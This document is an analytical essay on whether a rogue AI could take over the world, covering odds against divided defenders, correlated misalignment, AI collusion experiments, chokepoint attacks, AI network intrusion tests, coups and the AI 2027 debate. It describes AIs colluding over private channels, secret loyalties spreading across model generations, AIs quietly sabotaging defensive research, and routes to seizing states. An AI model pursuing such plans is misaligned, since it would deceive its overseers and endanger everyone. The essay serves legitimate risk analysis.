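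Wohlforth and his colleagues found hegemony likely when the leading state can govern conquered land well enough for each conquest to add to its power, and no new great powers arrive from outside. Europe was lucky that Russia and later the United States joined its wars against the strongest state on the continent. The world as a whole has no outside powers left, but newly trained AIs with different goals could play a similar part. A rogue AI might therefore regard even helpless humans as dangerous for as long as they could build a competing AI.

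The historical record counts against assuming that resistance will be united, but it is weaker evidence that a tiny attacker can win. Kaufman and colleagues treat at least one effective empire as necessary for hegemony in premodern systems, so the state that made the final conquests was usually already large. Rome began as a city, but it took centuries to dominate the Mediterranean. Even hegemons did not have complete control. Kaufman and colleagues count a system as hegemonic when one state dominates most of it, and Rome at its height still had independent neighbours in Scotland, Germany and Persia.

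A rogue AI would also differ from an ordinary great power in how threatening it looked. No serious military coalition formed against the United States after the Cold War, despite its enormous lead, and one common explanation is that states respond to threats rather than to power alone. An AI openly trying to rule the world would frighten almost every government, and few could treat it as a distant problem because it could reach any country through the internet. But if the AI passed for one country's weapon or one company's product, governments might balance against that country or company instead, and the AI could benefit from the quarrel.

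### One war or ten

The contest success function from the previous section can quantify the value of unity. With equal skill, an attacker with 1 unit of resources has about a 1% chance (1/101) of winning against united defenders with 100 units when *m* = 1. When *m* = 2, size matters more, and the chance falls to about 0.01%.

Now split the defenders into ten groups of 10. The attacker fights them one at a time and keeps whatever it captures, so it has 1 unit in the first fight, 11 in the second, 21 in the third, and so on up to 91. It has to win all ten. At *m* = 1 its chance is

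1/11 × 11/21 × 21/31 × … × 91/101 = 1/101.

Each denominator cancels the next numerator, so splitting the defenders makes no difference at all. At *m* = 2 the chance is

1/101 × 121/221 × 441/541 × … × 8,281/8,381 ≈ 0.34%,

which is 34 times as high as against united defenders. The table adds a case in which size matters less, and another in which the defenders split into a hundred groups of 1.

| Exponent *m* | United defenders | Ten groups of 10 | A hundred groups of 1 |
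|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 9.1% | 0.6% | practically zero |
| 1 | 1% | 1% | 1% |
| 2 | 0.01% | 0.34% | 27% |

Division among its opponents therefore helps the attacker only if larger forces win more than in proportion to their size (*m* above 1). If *m* is below 1, a small attacker does better to fight one big battle than several smaller ones, each of which it could lose.

At *m* = 2, most of the attacker's risk is in the first fight against one of the ten groups, which it has a 1% chance of winning. If it wins, it has a 55% chance of winning the second fight and a 34% chance of winning all nine that remain. Splitting the defenders into a hundred groups helps the attacker so much because the first fight is then evenly matched.

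Defenders who start out divided can remove most of the advantage this gives the attacker if they unite quickly. If the ten groups stay apart for the first fight but the other nine unite as soon as they see the result, the attacker's overall chance falls from 0.34% to 0.015%, close to what it would be if all ten had been united from the start. If they unite only after five defeats, its chance is still 0.19%.

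The attacker also has to make good use of what it captures, which corresponds to the condition Wohlforth and his co-authors identified for hegemony. If it could use only half of each group's resources, its chance against the ten groups would drop to about 0.06%.

Skill changes the result much more. An attacker that uses all its resources, including those it captures, ten times as well as the defenders use theirs has a 1% chance against united defenders at *m* = 2. Against ten separate groups it has a 49% chance, because it starts the first fight on equal terms. The example favors the attacker in some ways, since it loses nothing in the fights it wins and the remaining groups wait to be attacked one at a time.

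### Whose side would the other AIs take?

In that example, all 100 units begin on the defenders' side. If some of them are AIs, we need to show that they would take that side.

The philosophers Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein tentatively think people would be safer with many superintelligent AIs than with one. They imagine that each new AI has a 10% chance of being aligned, meaning its values match humanity's. If a single AI defeats all the others, people have a 10% chance of a friendly ruler, but if a large number survive, about 10% of them will be on humanity's side. Even the unfriendly majority might find people useful as coalition members, as small countries can be in international politics. They acknowledge that people could also die as bystanders in a long war between AIs.

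The comparison assumes that each AI's values are independent of the others'. With correlated misalignment, many AIs share the same unintended goals because they share a model, training data or training methods. Suppose, more optimistically than Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein, that any given AI has only a 10% chance of being misaligned. Among ten equally powerful AIs with independent chances, the probability that more than half are misaligned is about 0.015%. If all the AIs instead ran on three equally common models, at least two of the three would have to be misaligned, and the probability would be 2.8%. If they all ran on one model, it would be 10%, and adding more copies of that model would not reduce it.

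AI development favours this kind of concentration. Training a leading model is very expensive but running another copy is cheap, so many businesses use the same few models. Ownership of AI chips is also concentrated, but the largest owners rent many of theirs to others, so we can't infer from ownership how many different models run on them. If all of OpenAI's chips ran cooperating copies of one misaligned model, those copies would start with roughly a tenth of the world's AI computing capacity.

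Models from different companies may resemble one another too, because developers train them on much of the same public text and can also train a model on the answers of a rival's model. Barnett's point about later adjustments is a reason to expect models to differ. A bank's fraud detector and a game company's chatbot might start as the same model and end up behaving very differently. But adjusting how a model does its job need not change what it would do if it had a chance to gain power.

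AIs with the same flaw can also have conflicting goals. If every AI wants power for itself, their misalignment is perfectly correlated, but they are still rivals. They might all rebel during the same crisis, which is Carlsmith's short-term correlation, and then fight each other for power. People could lose whether the AIs are rivals or share a goal, but rivals would be much easier to play off against each other.

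Rivals are useful only if they exist when the attack comes. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein describe this with three lengths of time: how far the second AI lags behind the first, how long it takes to prepare an attack, and how long it takes to prepare a defence. In their simplest model, the first AI eliminates its competitors if

attack time < lag + defence time.

If the second AI is about 60 days behind the first, and an attack takes about 6 days and a defence about 3, the first AI almost always ends up alone. If the second AI is about 15 days behind and an attack takes about 30, the first AI's chance of ending up alone is only 0.3%. The leading companies are now within a few months of one another, which might be close enough to prevent a slow attack but not a fast one.

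The model assumes that an attack permanently disables anyone who has not prepared a defence. Hanson doubts that a small AI could launch such an attack, so the model can't settle the dispute. It does show that having several competing AI companies is not enough protection if the leader can strike before the next one is ready.

### Could AIs trust one another?

Conspirators need a way to find one another and a reason to believe what they hear. Stories about AI alliances often suppose that AIs could inspect one another's code to confirm that they would keep a bargain. An AI's owner can inspect it more easily than another company's AI can, so methods that let AIs prove their intentions to one another might also help people check those intentions. And if AIs plotted by email, an investigator could pretend to be an AI and ask to join.

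This argument probably fails if AIs become much better at hiding their thoughts than people and their tools are at reading them. People would use AI to improve those tools, but would then depend on the AIs that did the work. AIs with a shared origin could also trust each other more easily, since a copy knows a good deal about another copy without inspecting it.

Recent experiments give some evidence about AIs' willingness to collude, though in much less serious situations. *Voluntary Collusion with Secret Tools in Competing LLM Agents* (2026) put language models in competition and offered some of them secret tools for working together at the other players' expense. It tested twelve models with six wordings of the offer, some of which described the advantage as unfair. Many models accepted anyway, often while acknowledging the unfairness. Models that refused the offer when it was described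 as unfair, including leading models such as GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5, accepted the same tool when the wording was neutral. In games with four open-weight models, those that took the tools coordinated with each other, and the rewards became more unequal.

The effect of wording is the most worrying result, because it suggests that a model's refusal may depend on how someone describes the plan. A rogue AI recruiting others would presumably not describe its plan as a takeover. However, the experiment offered the models a tool for beating other AI players, so the result is evidence that models may cheat for an advantage, not that they feel loyalty to AIs as a group or would act against humans.

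*Colosseum* (2026) tested for collusion among agents that were supposed to cooperate. The experimenters gave two of the agents a private channel and compared the results with a control in which everyone used one public channel. The pair gained an advantage in 58% of the models tested without any encouragement to collude, and in 79% with it. An AI judge looking for signs of collusion found a clear increase in 11% of the models without encouragement and 79% with it.

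*Colosseum* takes the gap between 58% and 11% as a sign of hidden collusion. It could be, but the test counted any advantage above zero. If the private channel had made no difference, random variation would have put about half the models above zero, so 58% is weak evidence of spontaneous collusion. The 79% is much more convincing, and it shows that agents can work against their group when asked to. A successful plot might need only one AI trying to take over and many others that follow its requests.

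Neither experiment involved a large group of AIs keeping a dangerous secret for months or giving up something valuable to protect one another. The experiments are evidence that separate AIs won't always act as checks on each other, but much weaker evidence that AIs would unite in a rebellion.

### Would misaligned AIs side with each other or with people?

AIs might find a common cause even if they began with different goals. If the law lets people delete them, replace them or take their property, they may all prefer a change of government. Barnett took this possibility seriously and suggested giving AIs legal rights so they would have less reason to revolt together.

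A commenter replied that the timing might make such a settlement very difficult. Suppose some misaligned AIs gain a large advantage over people while researchers, helped by other AIs, are making quick progress on alignment. The misaligned AIs may expect to lose their advantage soon, so they have a reason to use it at once. Negotiating a peaceful transfer of that much power quickly is hard, and it would give up the element of surprise.

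Barnett objected that this treats "misaligned AIs" as one side in a war. He expected many competing people, companies, governments and AIs, with no clear line between the aligned and the misaligned. A trading AI that cheats its owner might have more in common with a human fraudster than with a military AI whose goal is to seize a country.

The commenter then asked what would happen if AIs could own property but not vote, and acquired more than 95% of the world's capital within a few years. Governments would be tempted to tax or confiscate it. Giving AIs political power to prevent this might mean abandoning one person, one vote. Barnett agreed that this was a real problem, and thought it a better argument for a sudden takeover than the others he had answered. He proposed building institutions flexible enough that nobody has to overthrow them to get a fair deal.

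Each side would have trouble making a believable offer. A government can promise an AI money, computing time or protection from deletion, but a later government could break the promise, and an AI that expects a newer model to replace it within months may not value a delayed reward. Rebel AIs can promise one another a share of the world, but no court would enforce the agreement after they won. The strongest might turn on its partners, and weaker AIs that foresaw this would have a reason to warn people instead.

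A single informer could be enough to expose a rogue AI. Suppose it has to approach 50 other AIs, and each has a 5% chance of reporting it. If they decide independently, the chance that all of them keep quiet is 0.95⁵⁰, or about 8%. If all 50 are copies that make the same decision, the chance is 95%. For real copies, it would fall between these figures, since they work for different people and receive different instructions. In the secret-tools experiment, a change of wording could turn a refusal into an acceptance, and it might just as easily lead a copy that would have helped the rogue AI to report it.

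## Can control be seized and held through a few critical points?

An attacker may not need to match the world economy if it can capture the few things the economy depends on. A power grid has control rooms, an army has a general staff, and most of the world's advanced chips come from one company. People who reply to Hanson this way often have in mind a single point of failure, a component whose loss or capture disables everything that depends on it.

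Such an attack could have three different results. Suppose an AI breaks into the control systems of a country's power grid. If it causes blackouts, it has disrupted the grid. If it can choose which cities get electricity, it commands the grid. If it can still choose a year later, after engineers have tried to disconnect it and soldiers have occupied the control rooms, it has lasting command. Hanson's argument is about lasting command, but most of the frightening examples are of disruption.

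Disruption lowers *R*, the resources of the rest of the world, without raising *A*, the AI's own. World output is about 1,260 times the resources of a rogue AI with $100 billion. If that AI destroyed 90% of world output, the remainder would still be 126 times its own resources. To reach parity, it would have to destroy 99.92%, including most of the power stations and chip factories it needs. Command is far more useful to the AI because, like theft, it adds to *A* whatever it takes from *R*.

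### Chips, cloud services and common software

Chip-making is probably the most concentrated of the world's important industries. TSMC makes most of the world's cutting-edge chips, largely in Taiwan, using machines that only ASML sells. A new factory takes years to build. The world's AI computing capacity has been growing 2.6-fold a year, so if production stopped for a year, capacity at the end of that year would be about 38% of what it would otherwise have been. But the chips already in data centres would keep working, and the attacker couldn't buy more either.

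Capturing a chip factory and keeping it running would be harder than wrecking it. A factory needs thousands of experienced staff and constant deliveries of chemicals and spare parts from several countries. Whoever seized the building could produce little if the staff went home and the deliveries stopped.

Cloud services are concentrated too, since Amazon, Microsoft and Google provide well over half of the world's rented computing. In October 2025, a fault in Amazon's Virginia data centres interrupted banks, games and messaging apps in many countries for most of a day. Widely installed software carries a similar risk, because one company can change millions of its customers' computers with a single update. (An AI model that many businesses use is another such point.)

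Economists have a standard answer to worries of this kind. When something becomes scarce, its price rises, and firms repair it, find another supplier or use something else. How well this works depends on what economists call the elasticity of substitution, σ, which measures how easily other inputs can replace the missing one. Suppose an input accounts for 1% of the economy's costs and an attacker destroys most of it, leaving a fraction *x*. In a formula that economists often use, output falls to

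[0.99 + 0.01*x*^((σ−1)/σ)]^(σ/(σ−1))

of its former level. If the attacker destroys 90% of the input, so that *x* is 0.1, the losses are:

| σ | How easily firms can replace the input | Fall in output |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Fairly easily | 2% |
| 0.5 | With difficulty | 8% |
| 0.2 | Hardly at all | 68% |
| 0 | Not at all | 90% |

(The figures for 1 and 0 are the limits that the formula approaches.) So an input can be a small part of the economy and its loss could still do serious harm. The economists' answer is stronger for later periods, because σ is usually low in the first hours of a crisis and rises as people find other ways of working. An attacker that relies on disruption has to achieve its aim before people adapt, or keep breaking whatever they fix.

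### The CrowdStrike failure

The best-known failure of this kind happened by accident on July 19, 2024, when the security company CrowdStrike sent out a faulty update to its Windows software and crashed computers around the world. Microsoft counted 8.5 million of them, less than 1% of all Windows devices, according to Doan and Day's *The worst IT catastrophe ever hit less than 1%* (2024). The damage was out of proportion to that share because CrowdStrike's customers included airlines, hospitals and large companies. In *CrowdStrike says most Falcon sensors now up and running*, Computer Weekly blamed part of the danger on how much critical technology comes from a few suppliers.

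Recovery was fast. CrowdStrike's *Channel File 291 Incident* (2024) reports that customers restored many systems within hours. Within a week, according to CBS News, more than 97% of the company's Windows sensors, the programs it installs on customers' machines, were back online. By July 29 the figure was about 99%, within the normal weekly variation. These percentages include any sensors on machines that never crashed, so the crashed machines may have recovered somewhat more slowly. Delta, the airline that suffered most, cancelled thousands of flights but was back to normal after six days, according to CRN's *CrowdStrike CEO Kurtz*.

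Parametrix, an insurance services firm, estimated the cost to the 500 largest American companies at more than $5 billion, or about 0.004% of this year's world output. Even if the total cost were ten times as high, it would be only about 0.04% of world output.

This is good evidence for the economists, but conditions favoured recovery. CrowdStrike withdrew the faulty file in less than two hours and helped its customers remove it, which a hostile AI presumably would not do. The update didn't destroy customers' data, and more than 99% of the world's Windows computers were still working.

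A deliberate attack in June 2017 is a harder test. Russian military hackers spread a destructive program called NotPetya through updates to Ukrainian accounting software, and it soon reached companies worldwide. The shipping company Maersk rebuilt about 4,000 servers and 45,000 computers in ten days, while its staff handled much of the cargo without computers. But it was lucky that a power cut had taken a machine in its Ghana office offline before the attack, because that machine held the only surviving copy of some essential network data. The White House estimated the total damage from the attack at $10 billion.

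So firms do repair and reroute, even after an attack meant to stop them. But neither case involved an attack on nearly everything at once. CrowdStrike's customers and Maersk could both rely on electricity, telephones and replacement equipment from places that still worked. If an attacker took those away too, recovery would be much slower and a great many people might die, but the attacker still wouldn't be governing anybody. NotPetya stopped Maersk from running its ports for a while without giving the hackers the ability to run them.

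### Breaking into a network

An intruder can sometimes take command of computers rather than crash them, and AI has become much better at this in 2026. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) built a simulated company network called Zero Energy with strong defences and no deliberately planted way in. In AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), two OpenAI models broke into it without human help in every completed run. The older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. No model had completed AISI's simulated attack on a small, weakly defended company until April.

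AISI gave the models a connected computer, without login details or hints, and they had to gain administrative control of the part of the network used for research. *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra took 15.4 hours in its median run and cost $168, while GPT-6 Astra took 42.6 hours and cost $429. A rogue AI with $100 million could pay for almost 600,000 runs at $168 each, so the resource ratio is clearly the wrong measure for attacks of this kind.

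However, the test conditions helped the models in several ways. AISI had turned off the safeguards that normally make the models refuse such work. The network had automatic protection software, but no person or AI watched for intruders or responded to them. AISI had to switch off one important set of Windows protections because they didn't work well in the simulation, and the software lacked recent security updates. A mistake in setting up the network also let the models reach protected machines more easily than AISI had intended.

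Zero Energy also differed from most real companies because it was small, had no real users and did not use cloud services. These differences could make it easier or harder to attack than a real network. Real companies often have better monitoring, but they also have old, forgotten machines that nobody has secured.

A separate evaluation suggests that AI models have improved faster at breaking into networks than at staying hidden. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by the AI security company Irregular, reports results from a set of short tests. GPT-6 Astra scored 100% at simulated network attacks, up from 94% for GPT-5.6 Sol, but only 52% at evading detection, compared with 51% for the older model. It did not succeed against fully hardened targets. To keep control of a network, an intruder has to stay hidden or be impossible to remove, and there is much less evidence that AI can do either than that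 it can break in.

Criminals are already using weaker tools. *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) reported that AI-assisted attacks had grown since September but exploited familiar weaknesses. The agency thought that established security practices still worked but that organisations that neglected them had less room for error.

An attacker who has administrative control of a company's computers still needs its staff to obey in order to run the company. Managers can unplug the machines, and employees can question strange instructions.

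### Coups as coordination games

In a successful coup, a few officers take over a whole state, including an army, a treasury and a civil service that they could never have built or bought. For *Seizing Power*, the political scientist Naunihal Singh studied why some coups succeed and others fail, collecting data on 471 attempts between 1950 and 2000 and interviewing participants for 300 hours.

Most of the Ghanaian officers whom Singh interviewed about coups backed whichever side they expected to win, to protect themselves and their soldiers. They said that their political beliefs had little to do with their choice. Choosing the wrong side is extremely dangerous, as The Strategy Bridge's *#Reviewing Seizing Power* points out. *The Not-So-Secret Ingredients of Military Coups* (Orbach, 2017), a review of Singh's book, explains that Singh rejected two ideas people often have about coups. One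 is that a coup is a small battle, which the stronger or more skilful side wins, and the other is that it is a violent election, in which officers support the side they agree with.

Game theorists call this a coordination game, because each player does best by choosing what the others choose. A simple version shows how it works. Let *p* be an officer's estimate of the chance that the coup will succeed. Let *b* be how much better it is to end up on the winning side than on the losing one, and let *v* be the value the officer places on staying loyal to the government. Joining the coup is worth *pb* and staying loyal is worth (1 − *p*)*b* + *v*, so the officer joins if

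*p* > ½ + *v*/(2*b*).

If *b* is ten times as large as *v*, an officer who prefers the government will still join once the coup's chance of success seems higher than 55%. But that chance depends on what the other officers do, and they are all making the same calculation. If they all expect the same outcome, that outcome will happen.

Suppose the plotters command 5 of an army's 100 battalions. If they had to fight the other 95, their chance of winning would be about 0.3%, using the contest success function with *m* = 2 and equal skill. If they can convince the other commanders that most of the army has already joined, they may get all 95 without fighting.

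This is why plotters try to seize the main television and radio stations. Singh thinks plotters should use the stations to announce that they have already won, rather than to explain why they deserve to win. He also found that coups led by senior generals succeed more often than those led by junior officers, since generals have more influence over what everyone else believes.

A stronger side can also lose because of what people believe. In August 1991, Soviet hardliners who tried to seize power had far more force than the supporters of Russian president Boris Yeltsin. Yeltsin's side convinced the public and the army that soldiers were deserting the plotters in large numbers. The plotters came to doubt that their troops would obey them, called off an attack on the parliament, and soon gave up.

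Orbach finds the theory useful but thinks Singh pushed it too far. Seven of Singh's eight detailed case studies come from Ghana, and the data leave out every coup before 1950. Orbach's own examples suggest that loyalty can matter a great deal. In July 1944, German officers who had tried to kill Hitler assured others that the whole army was with them, but they lost their supporters once the radio announced that Hitler was alive. In February 1936, rebel officers occupied much of central Tokyo, and some undecided officers seemed ready to join them until the emperor ordered the army to put down the revolt. In the formula, *v* had reached or passed *b*, the point at which an officer will stay loyal even if the coup is certain to succeed.

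Controlling what people believe has also become harder. In 2016, Turkish rebels took over a television station, but President Erdoğan addressed the country by phone on another channel, and crowds surrounded the rebels' tanks. In WNYC Studios' *Breaking News Consumers Handbook*, Singh said that the rebels had also made the mistake of having a newscaster read their anonymous statement, so nobody knew who was leading the coup.

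This problem would be even worse for an AI. It could forge orders and broadcasts, perhaps very convincingly, and talk to every officer at once. But it has no rank, and few officers would expect their colleagues to obey it, so each would have a reason to stay loyal. It would do better to act through a human leader or pretend to be one.

### How often coups succeed and how long they last

About half of all coup attempts succeed. The Cline Center's *Coup d'État Project* lists 472 successful coups and 408 failed attempts from 1945 to early 2026, a success rate of 54%. It also lists 281 conspiracies that never became attempts, and counting those as failures lowers the rate to 41%. Powell and Thyne published the other main dataset in *Global instances of coups from 1950 to 2010* (2011) and have updated it since. *Coups and regimes* counts 491 attempts in it since 1950, of which 245 succeeded.

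These rates are far higher than you would expect from comparing resources, but they don't apply to a random plotter in a random country. People usually attempt a coup when they think they can win, and they are already inside the government or the army. The 491 attempts took place over more than 12,000 country-years, or about one every 24 years for an average country, but eleven countries account for 154 of them. Success rates vary greatly even among those eleven. All 13 attempts in Venezuela failed, whereas 9 of 13 in Haiti succeeded.

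Powell and Thyne count a coup as successful if the plotters or their agents hold power for at least seven days. Success by this definition shows that they took control, but it is very little evidence that they kept it for long. Bolivia has had 11 successful coups since 1950, or roughly one every seven years, so many of its rulers could not have lasted long.

A successful coup can lead to decades of rule, but it doesn't guarantee it. Jerry Rawlings, an air force officer, took power in Ghana in June 1979 and handed it to an elected government less than four months later. He seized it again at the end of 1981 and stayed until 2001, winning two elections along the way. Syria had three coups in 1949 alone, but after Hafez al-Assad took over in 1970, he and his son ruled for 54 years.

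Much of the danger to rulers comes from the people they depend on. Leaders lost power irregularly in roughly 145 cases between 1945 and 2015, and more than half of these were coups, according to figures in *Leadership Transitions and Survival*. A ruler who needs officers to stay in power can never be quite sure of their loyalty, a problem that AI might solve.

### AI-enabled coups

*AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) considers what would happen if AI systems could do the work of soldiers and officials. Today even a dictator needs thousands of people to follow orders, and any of them may refuse. Mature democracies rarely have coups, partly because soldiers are loyal to democratic institutions and expect other soldiers to be loyal too. If AI systems replaced those soldiers, plotters would no longer have to convince soldiers that enough others would back a coup, and a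 single person might be able to carry one out.

Davidson and colleagues were thinking of AI that surpasses the best human experts at tasks such as designing weapons, planning and hacking. They worried about AI that openly obeys one leader, AI that is secretly loyal to somebody, and small groups that keep the most powerful systems for themselves. The plotters in their scenarios are mostly company executives, heads of state and military officials. A rogue AI could follow some of the same routes by itself, but not all of them:

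| Route | Would a rogue AI need a human leader? |
|---|---|
| A leader orders military AI, designed to obey that leader, to seize power | Yes, unless it could impersonate the leader |
| Military AI with a secret loyalty turns against the government | No, if the loyalty is to the AI's own goals |
| An attacker hacks the army's robots and drones | No |
| A company or official secretly builds a private army | Probably at first, to get land, money and factories |
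| Generals stage an ordinary coup, or a president gradually removes the checks on presidential power | Yes, with the AI as adviser |

Secret loyalties could spread before any army was involved. In the paper's example, the head of an AI company tells the AIs that do its research to make the next generation of models secretly loyal to that person. That generation does the same to its successors, and the army eventually buys one of these models. A misaligned AI that did a company's research could pass on its own goals in the same way. Davidson and colleagues acknowledge that methods for detecting hidden loyalties will also improve, but they fear that outside auditors may have weaker AI than the company they are inspecting, or too little access to its models.

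Hacking an army's systems would be easier if one company's AI had designed most of them, because they might then share the same flaws. An attacker wouldn't have to capture every system. Some past coups succeeded with only a few battalions, when the plotters could keep other units from intervening.

All of the military routes except building a private army work only if the state has already deployed autonomous weapons widely. Armies don't have robot soldiers today, so a rogue AI could not use them to stage a coup. The paper also suggests that governments could block these routes by buying military AI from several independent companies, making sure that no one person commands enough of it to seize power, and fitting autonomous weapons with off switches that work without the AI's cooperation. An army at war might skip some of these precautions.

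A takeover that starts with a human leader can still end with an AI in charge. Davidson and colleagues note that plotters might unwittingly use misaligned AI, which could let their coup succeed and then take power itself. A commenter on *AI-enabled coups*, a forum post about their paper, argued that this is quite likely to happen if someone attempts such a coup. People who use AI to seize a country have to trust the AI with force, and they can't easily use other people to keep it under control.

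Rule by machines might also last longer than rule by a junta. Robot soldiers would have no reason to defect to a rival general, and strikes would achieve little if AI did most of the work. Davidson and colleagues think such a ruler could stay in power indefinitely. Nobody can test this yet, but it follows from their assumptions, which remove the main reason past coup leaders lost power. It also requires reliable machines that the country can repair and replace without foreign help.

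### Would one country be enough?

The United States would be the most valuable country to capture. It accounts for about a quarter of the world's output and a third of its military spending, and five American companies own 71% of the world's AI computing capacity. If an AI commanded all this, the rest of the world would have three times its output and twice its military budget, but less than half its computing capacity.

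With equal skill and *m* = 2, a side at a 3 to 1 disadvantage has a 10% chance of winning, and a side at a 2 to 1 disadvantage has a 20% chance. An AI twice as effective as its opponents would have about a 31% chance at 3 to 1 and a 50% chance at 2 to 1. By these measures, capturing one very large state would improve a rogue AI's chances of winning far more than decades of ordinary growth would.

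But those odds assume that the AI takes over a country that still works. Some states and military units might refuse to obey it, and many workers might stay at home. ASML and TSMC could stop sending machines and chips. The other nuclear powers would still have their weapons. Nuclear threats might be less effective against an AI, since it may not care what happens to American cities, but it would care about its data centres and power stations, which missiles can also destroy.

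Repeating the coup elsewhere would be difficult. If an AI had a 50% chance of success in each of the nine nuclear-armed states, which is generous, and the attempts were independent, it would have a 0.2% chance of capturing all nine. The chance would be much higher if their armies all used the same AI model, but neither China nor the United States is likely to let an AI made by a company from the other country run its missiles.

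Other governments would have a strong reason to unite against an AI that openly overthrew the American government. If it ruled through a president who seemed to be in charge, they might notice nothing unusual. But the AI would then have to keep acting like a more or less normal government, and any attempt to conquer other countries would give them the usual reasons to resist.

Davidson and colleagues accept that a coup in one country is only a first step. They suggest that a country with superintelligent AI might then dominate other countries by stopping them from building their own, by inventing weapons that change the military balance as much as nuclear weapons did, or by growing its economy faster than theirs for long enough. If the plotters control only one state, outsiders could stop them from making their rule permanent. But other governments might prefer to leave the regime alone,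 and could even sign a treaty promising to do so. The regime could then hold that country for a very long time without ever controlling the world.

An AI that captured a single state would therefore probably gain control of the world only if that state was already far ahead of the others or could disarm them before they acted. Neither condition holds now, because no state has a large lead in AI.

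## Would defenders notice and react in time?

Premise 5 requires the rest of the world to resist both together and in time. In the first section's inequality, *f* includes only the resources that join the fight soon enough to affect the outcome.

Defenders have to get through four stages. Somebody must detect that an AI is doing something it shouldn't, people must agree on what this means, those in charge must decide how to respond, and others must then carry out the decision. If the stages take times *t*₁, *t*₂, *t*₃ and *t*₄, and the AI's position becomes irreversible after a time *T*, the defenders succeed only if

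*t*₁ + *t*₂ + *t*₃ + *t*₄ < *T*.

### From detection to action

Developers detect misbehaviour mainly by monitoring what a model does and what it writes while reasoning. This works best on a model that isn't trying to hide anything. A rogue AI would have a strong reason to behave well until it was ready to take control, and its early mistakes might look like ordinary bugs.

Agreement is hard because most alarms are false. As an invented example, suppose a company runs a million AI tasks a day and one of them is dangerous. A monitor that catches 99% of dangerous tasks and wrongly flags 0.1% of harmless ones will raise about 1,000 false alarms for each real one, so whoever reads an alert will usually be right to assume it is false.

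A company that considers only its own losses will ignore some warnings that everyone else would want it to take seriously. Suppose that shutting down its models for a week would cost the company $1 billion and would certainly prevent a takeover. If the company has $1 trillion to lose, shutting them down is in its own interest only when the chance of a takeover is above 1 in 1,000. If the world has $100 trillion to lose, a shutdown is in the world's interest when the chance is above 1 in 100,000.

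A developer can stop a model on its own machines in seconds, but replacing insecure software across a country or fitting its buildings with air filters can take years.

### AI 2027 and the second-strongest AI

In April 2025, Kokotajlo, Scott Alexander and others published *AI 2027*, a scenario in which the defenders hardly get past the first stage. OpenBrain, a fictional American company, uses AI to speed up its research until its models far surpass humans. The company and the government trust these models, which secretly have goals of their own. In the worse of two endings, the American and Chinese AIs create a joint successor, Consensus-1, which covers prairies and icecaps with factories and solar panels. In mid-2030 it infects almost everyone with biological weapons that spread silently, then triggers them with a chemical spray.

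Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, answered AI 2027 with an essay that July. Kokotajlo (2025) reposted the essay in *Vitalik's Response to AI 2027* and replied point by point.

Buterin expected slower progress, but accepted the scenario's pace for the sake of argument. He objected that in the scenario the strongest AI gains almost godlike powers while everyone else's defences stay about the same, although AI has cured cancer and ageing by 2029. He argued that if the strongest AI can turn forests and fields into factories by 2030, the second-strongest can fit our buildings with sensors, ultraviolet lamps and air filters by then.

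He estimated how much this would slow the spread of an airborne disease. Cleaner air might cut transmission fourfold, instant tests that prompt people to isolate might cut it threefold, and a stronger immune response might cut it by a factor of 1.5, for a combined 18-fold reduction. A person with measles, one of the most contagious diseases known, infects about 12 to 18 others if nobody is immune. These measures would lower that number to between 0.7 and 1, and an outbreak dies out once it is below 1.

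Buterin estimated that the equipment could cut transmission perhaps 10- to 20-fold, and said that even measles could then no longer spread. But a tenfold cut would not stop measles, since each patient would still infect 1.2 to 1.8 others. The estimate also assumes that nearly everyone has the equipment, and an AI could design a pathogen more contagious than measles.

He was similarly optimistic about hacking. At first, an attacker with the only superintelligent bug-finder would find many flaws. But if software developers had such tools too, they could remove the flaws before releasing their programs. He proposed countering an extremely persuasive AI by giving people a slightly weaker AI that is loyal to them and checks what they read. If time was short, it might be enough to equip politicians, civil servants and a few people in key companies.

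Buterin thought that a good chance of even partial failure might deter an AI that already had a comfortable position, though he did not promise a clean human victory. His defences also require that Consensus-1 does not already run all the world's physical security, cannot disable everyone's defences by hacking, and has not persuaded people that they don't need any.

### Who would build the defences?

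Abram Demski, an AI alignment researcher, objected that in *AI 2027* the defensive technology would come from AIs, and that all the best AIs are on one side. Those AIs could fail to invent an air filter or vaccine that would stop the takeover, or produce a poor version. He doubted that more companies would solve this, because even hundreds of them would train their models with similar methods and data. He also thought a superintelligence would probably find a better way to kill people than any humans can suggest, so showing how to stop one particular weapon proves little.

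Kokotajlo thought the AIs could do bad defensive work without arousing suspicion, by funding all sorts of impressive projects except the ones that would stop them. Davidson suggested that the company test for this by asking its AI for the 50 most promising defences and asking human experts for their own 50. If the experts had an excellent idea that the AI had missed, this would be some evidence of sabotage, and the company could train the AI not to do it again.

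Kokotajlo answered that OpenBrain's employees would have the same trouble judging their AIs as the public has judging OpenAI's leaders. Experts could easily list reforms that would stop those leaders from gaining too much unaccountable power, he said. OpenAI has not adopted most of them, but this doesn't convince the public that its leaders are evil, because people disagree about which reforms matter. Lukas Finnveden, who has worked with Davidson on AI-enabled coups, replied that employees have far more power over their own AI than a few campaigners have over OpenAI. Kokotajlo accepted that a company whose staff were united in distrusting the AI would be different from the one he had imagined, where the leaders trusted it and a few junior employees didn't.

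So they disagree largely about the second stage. Davidson's test would produce evidence, but such evidence is easy to explain away, and people who already trust the AI probably will. The test works much better as a routine check that starts before anybody has a reason to defend the AI's reputation.

Yudkowsky, who had not yet read Buterin's essay, objected more generally to the hope that defensive AI will stay ahead. Some people had developed delusions after long conversations with chatbots, and he asked where to find the AI that talks them out of it and why nobody had built it beforehand. He added that even Covid-19 had not led governments to shut down laboratory research that makes viruses more dangerous.

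His examples show that people may not build a defence even when they can. But chatbot delusions harm a small fraction of users, and companies could stay in business without solving the problem. Banks and cloud companies lose money when criminals break in, so they do pay for security in advance. Protection against a takeover is more like protection against a pandemic, which benefits everyone but few people will buy for themselves.

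### Is a six-month lag fatal?

Kokotajlo agreed that a friendly rival AI with careful preparation could foil any particular attack, such as a bioweapon, but he doubted that such an AI would exist. OpenBrain might merge with its competitors or drive them out of business, and making an AI trustworthy would probably set a company back by more than three months. If the friendly AIs were six months behind, he feared they would lose. He would have been more hopeful if several American companies were within three months of one another.

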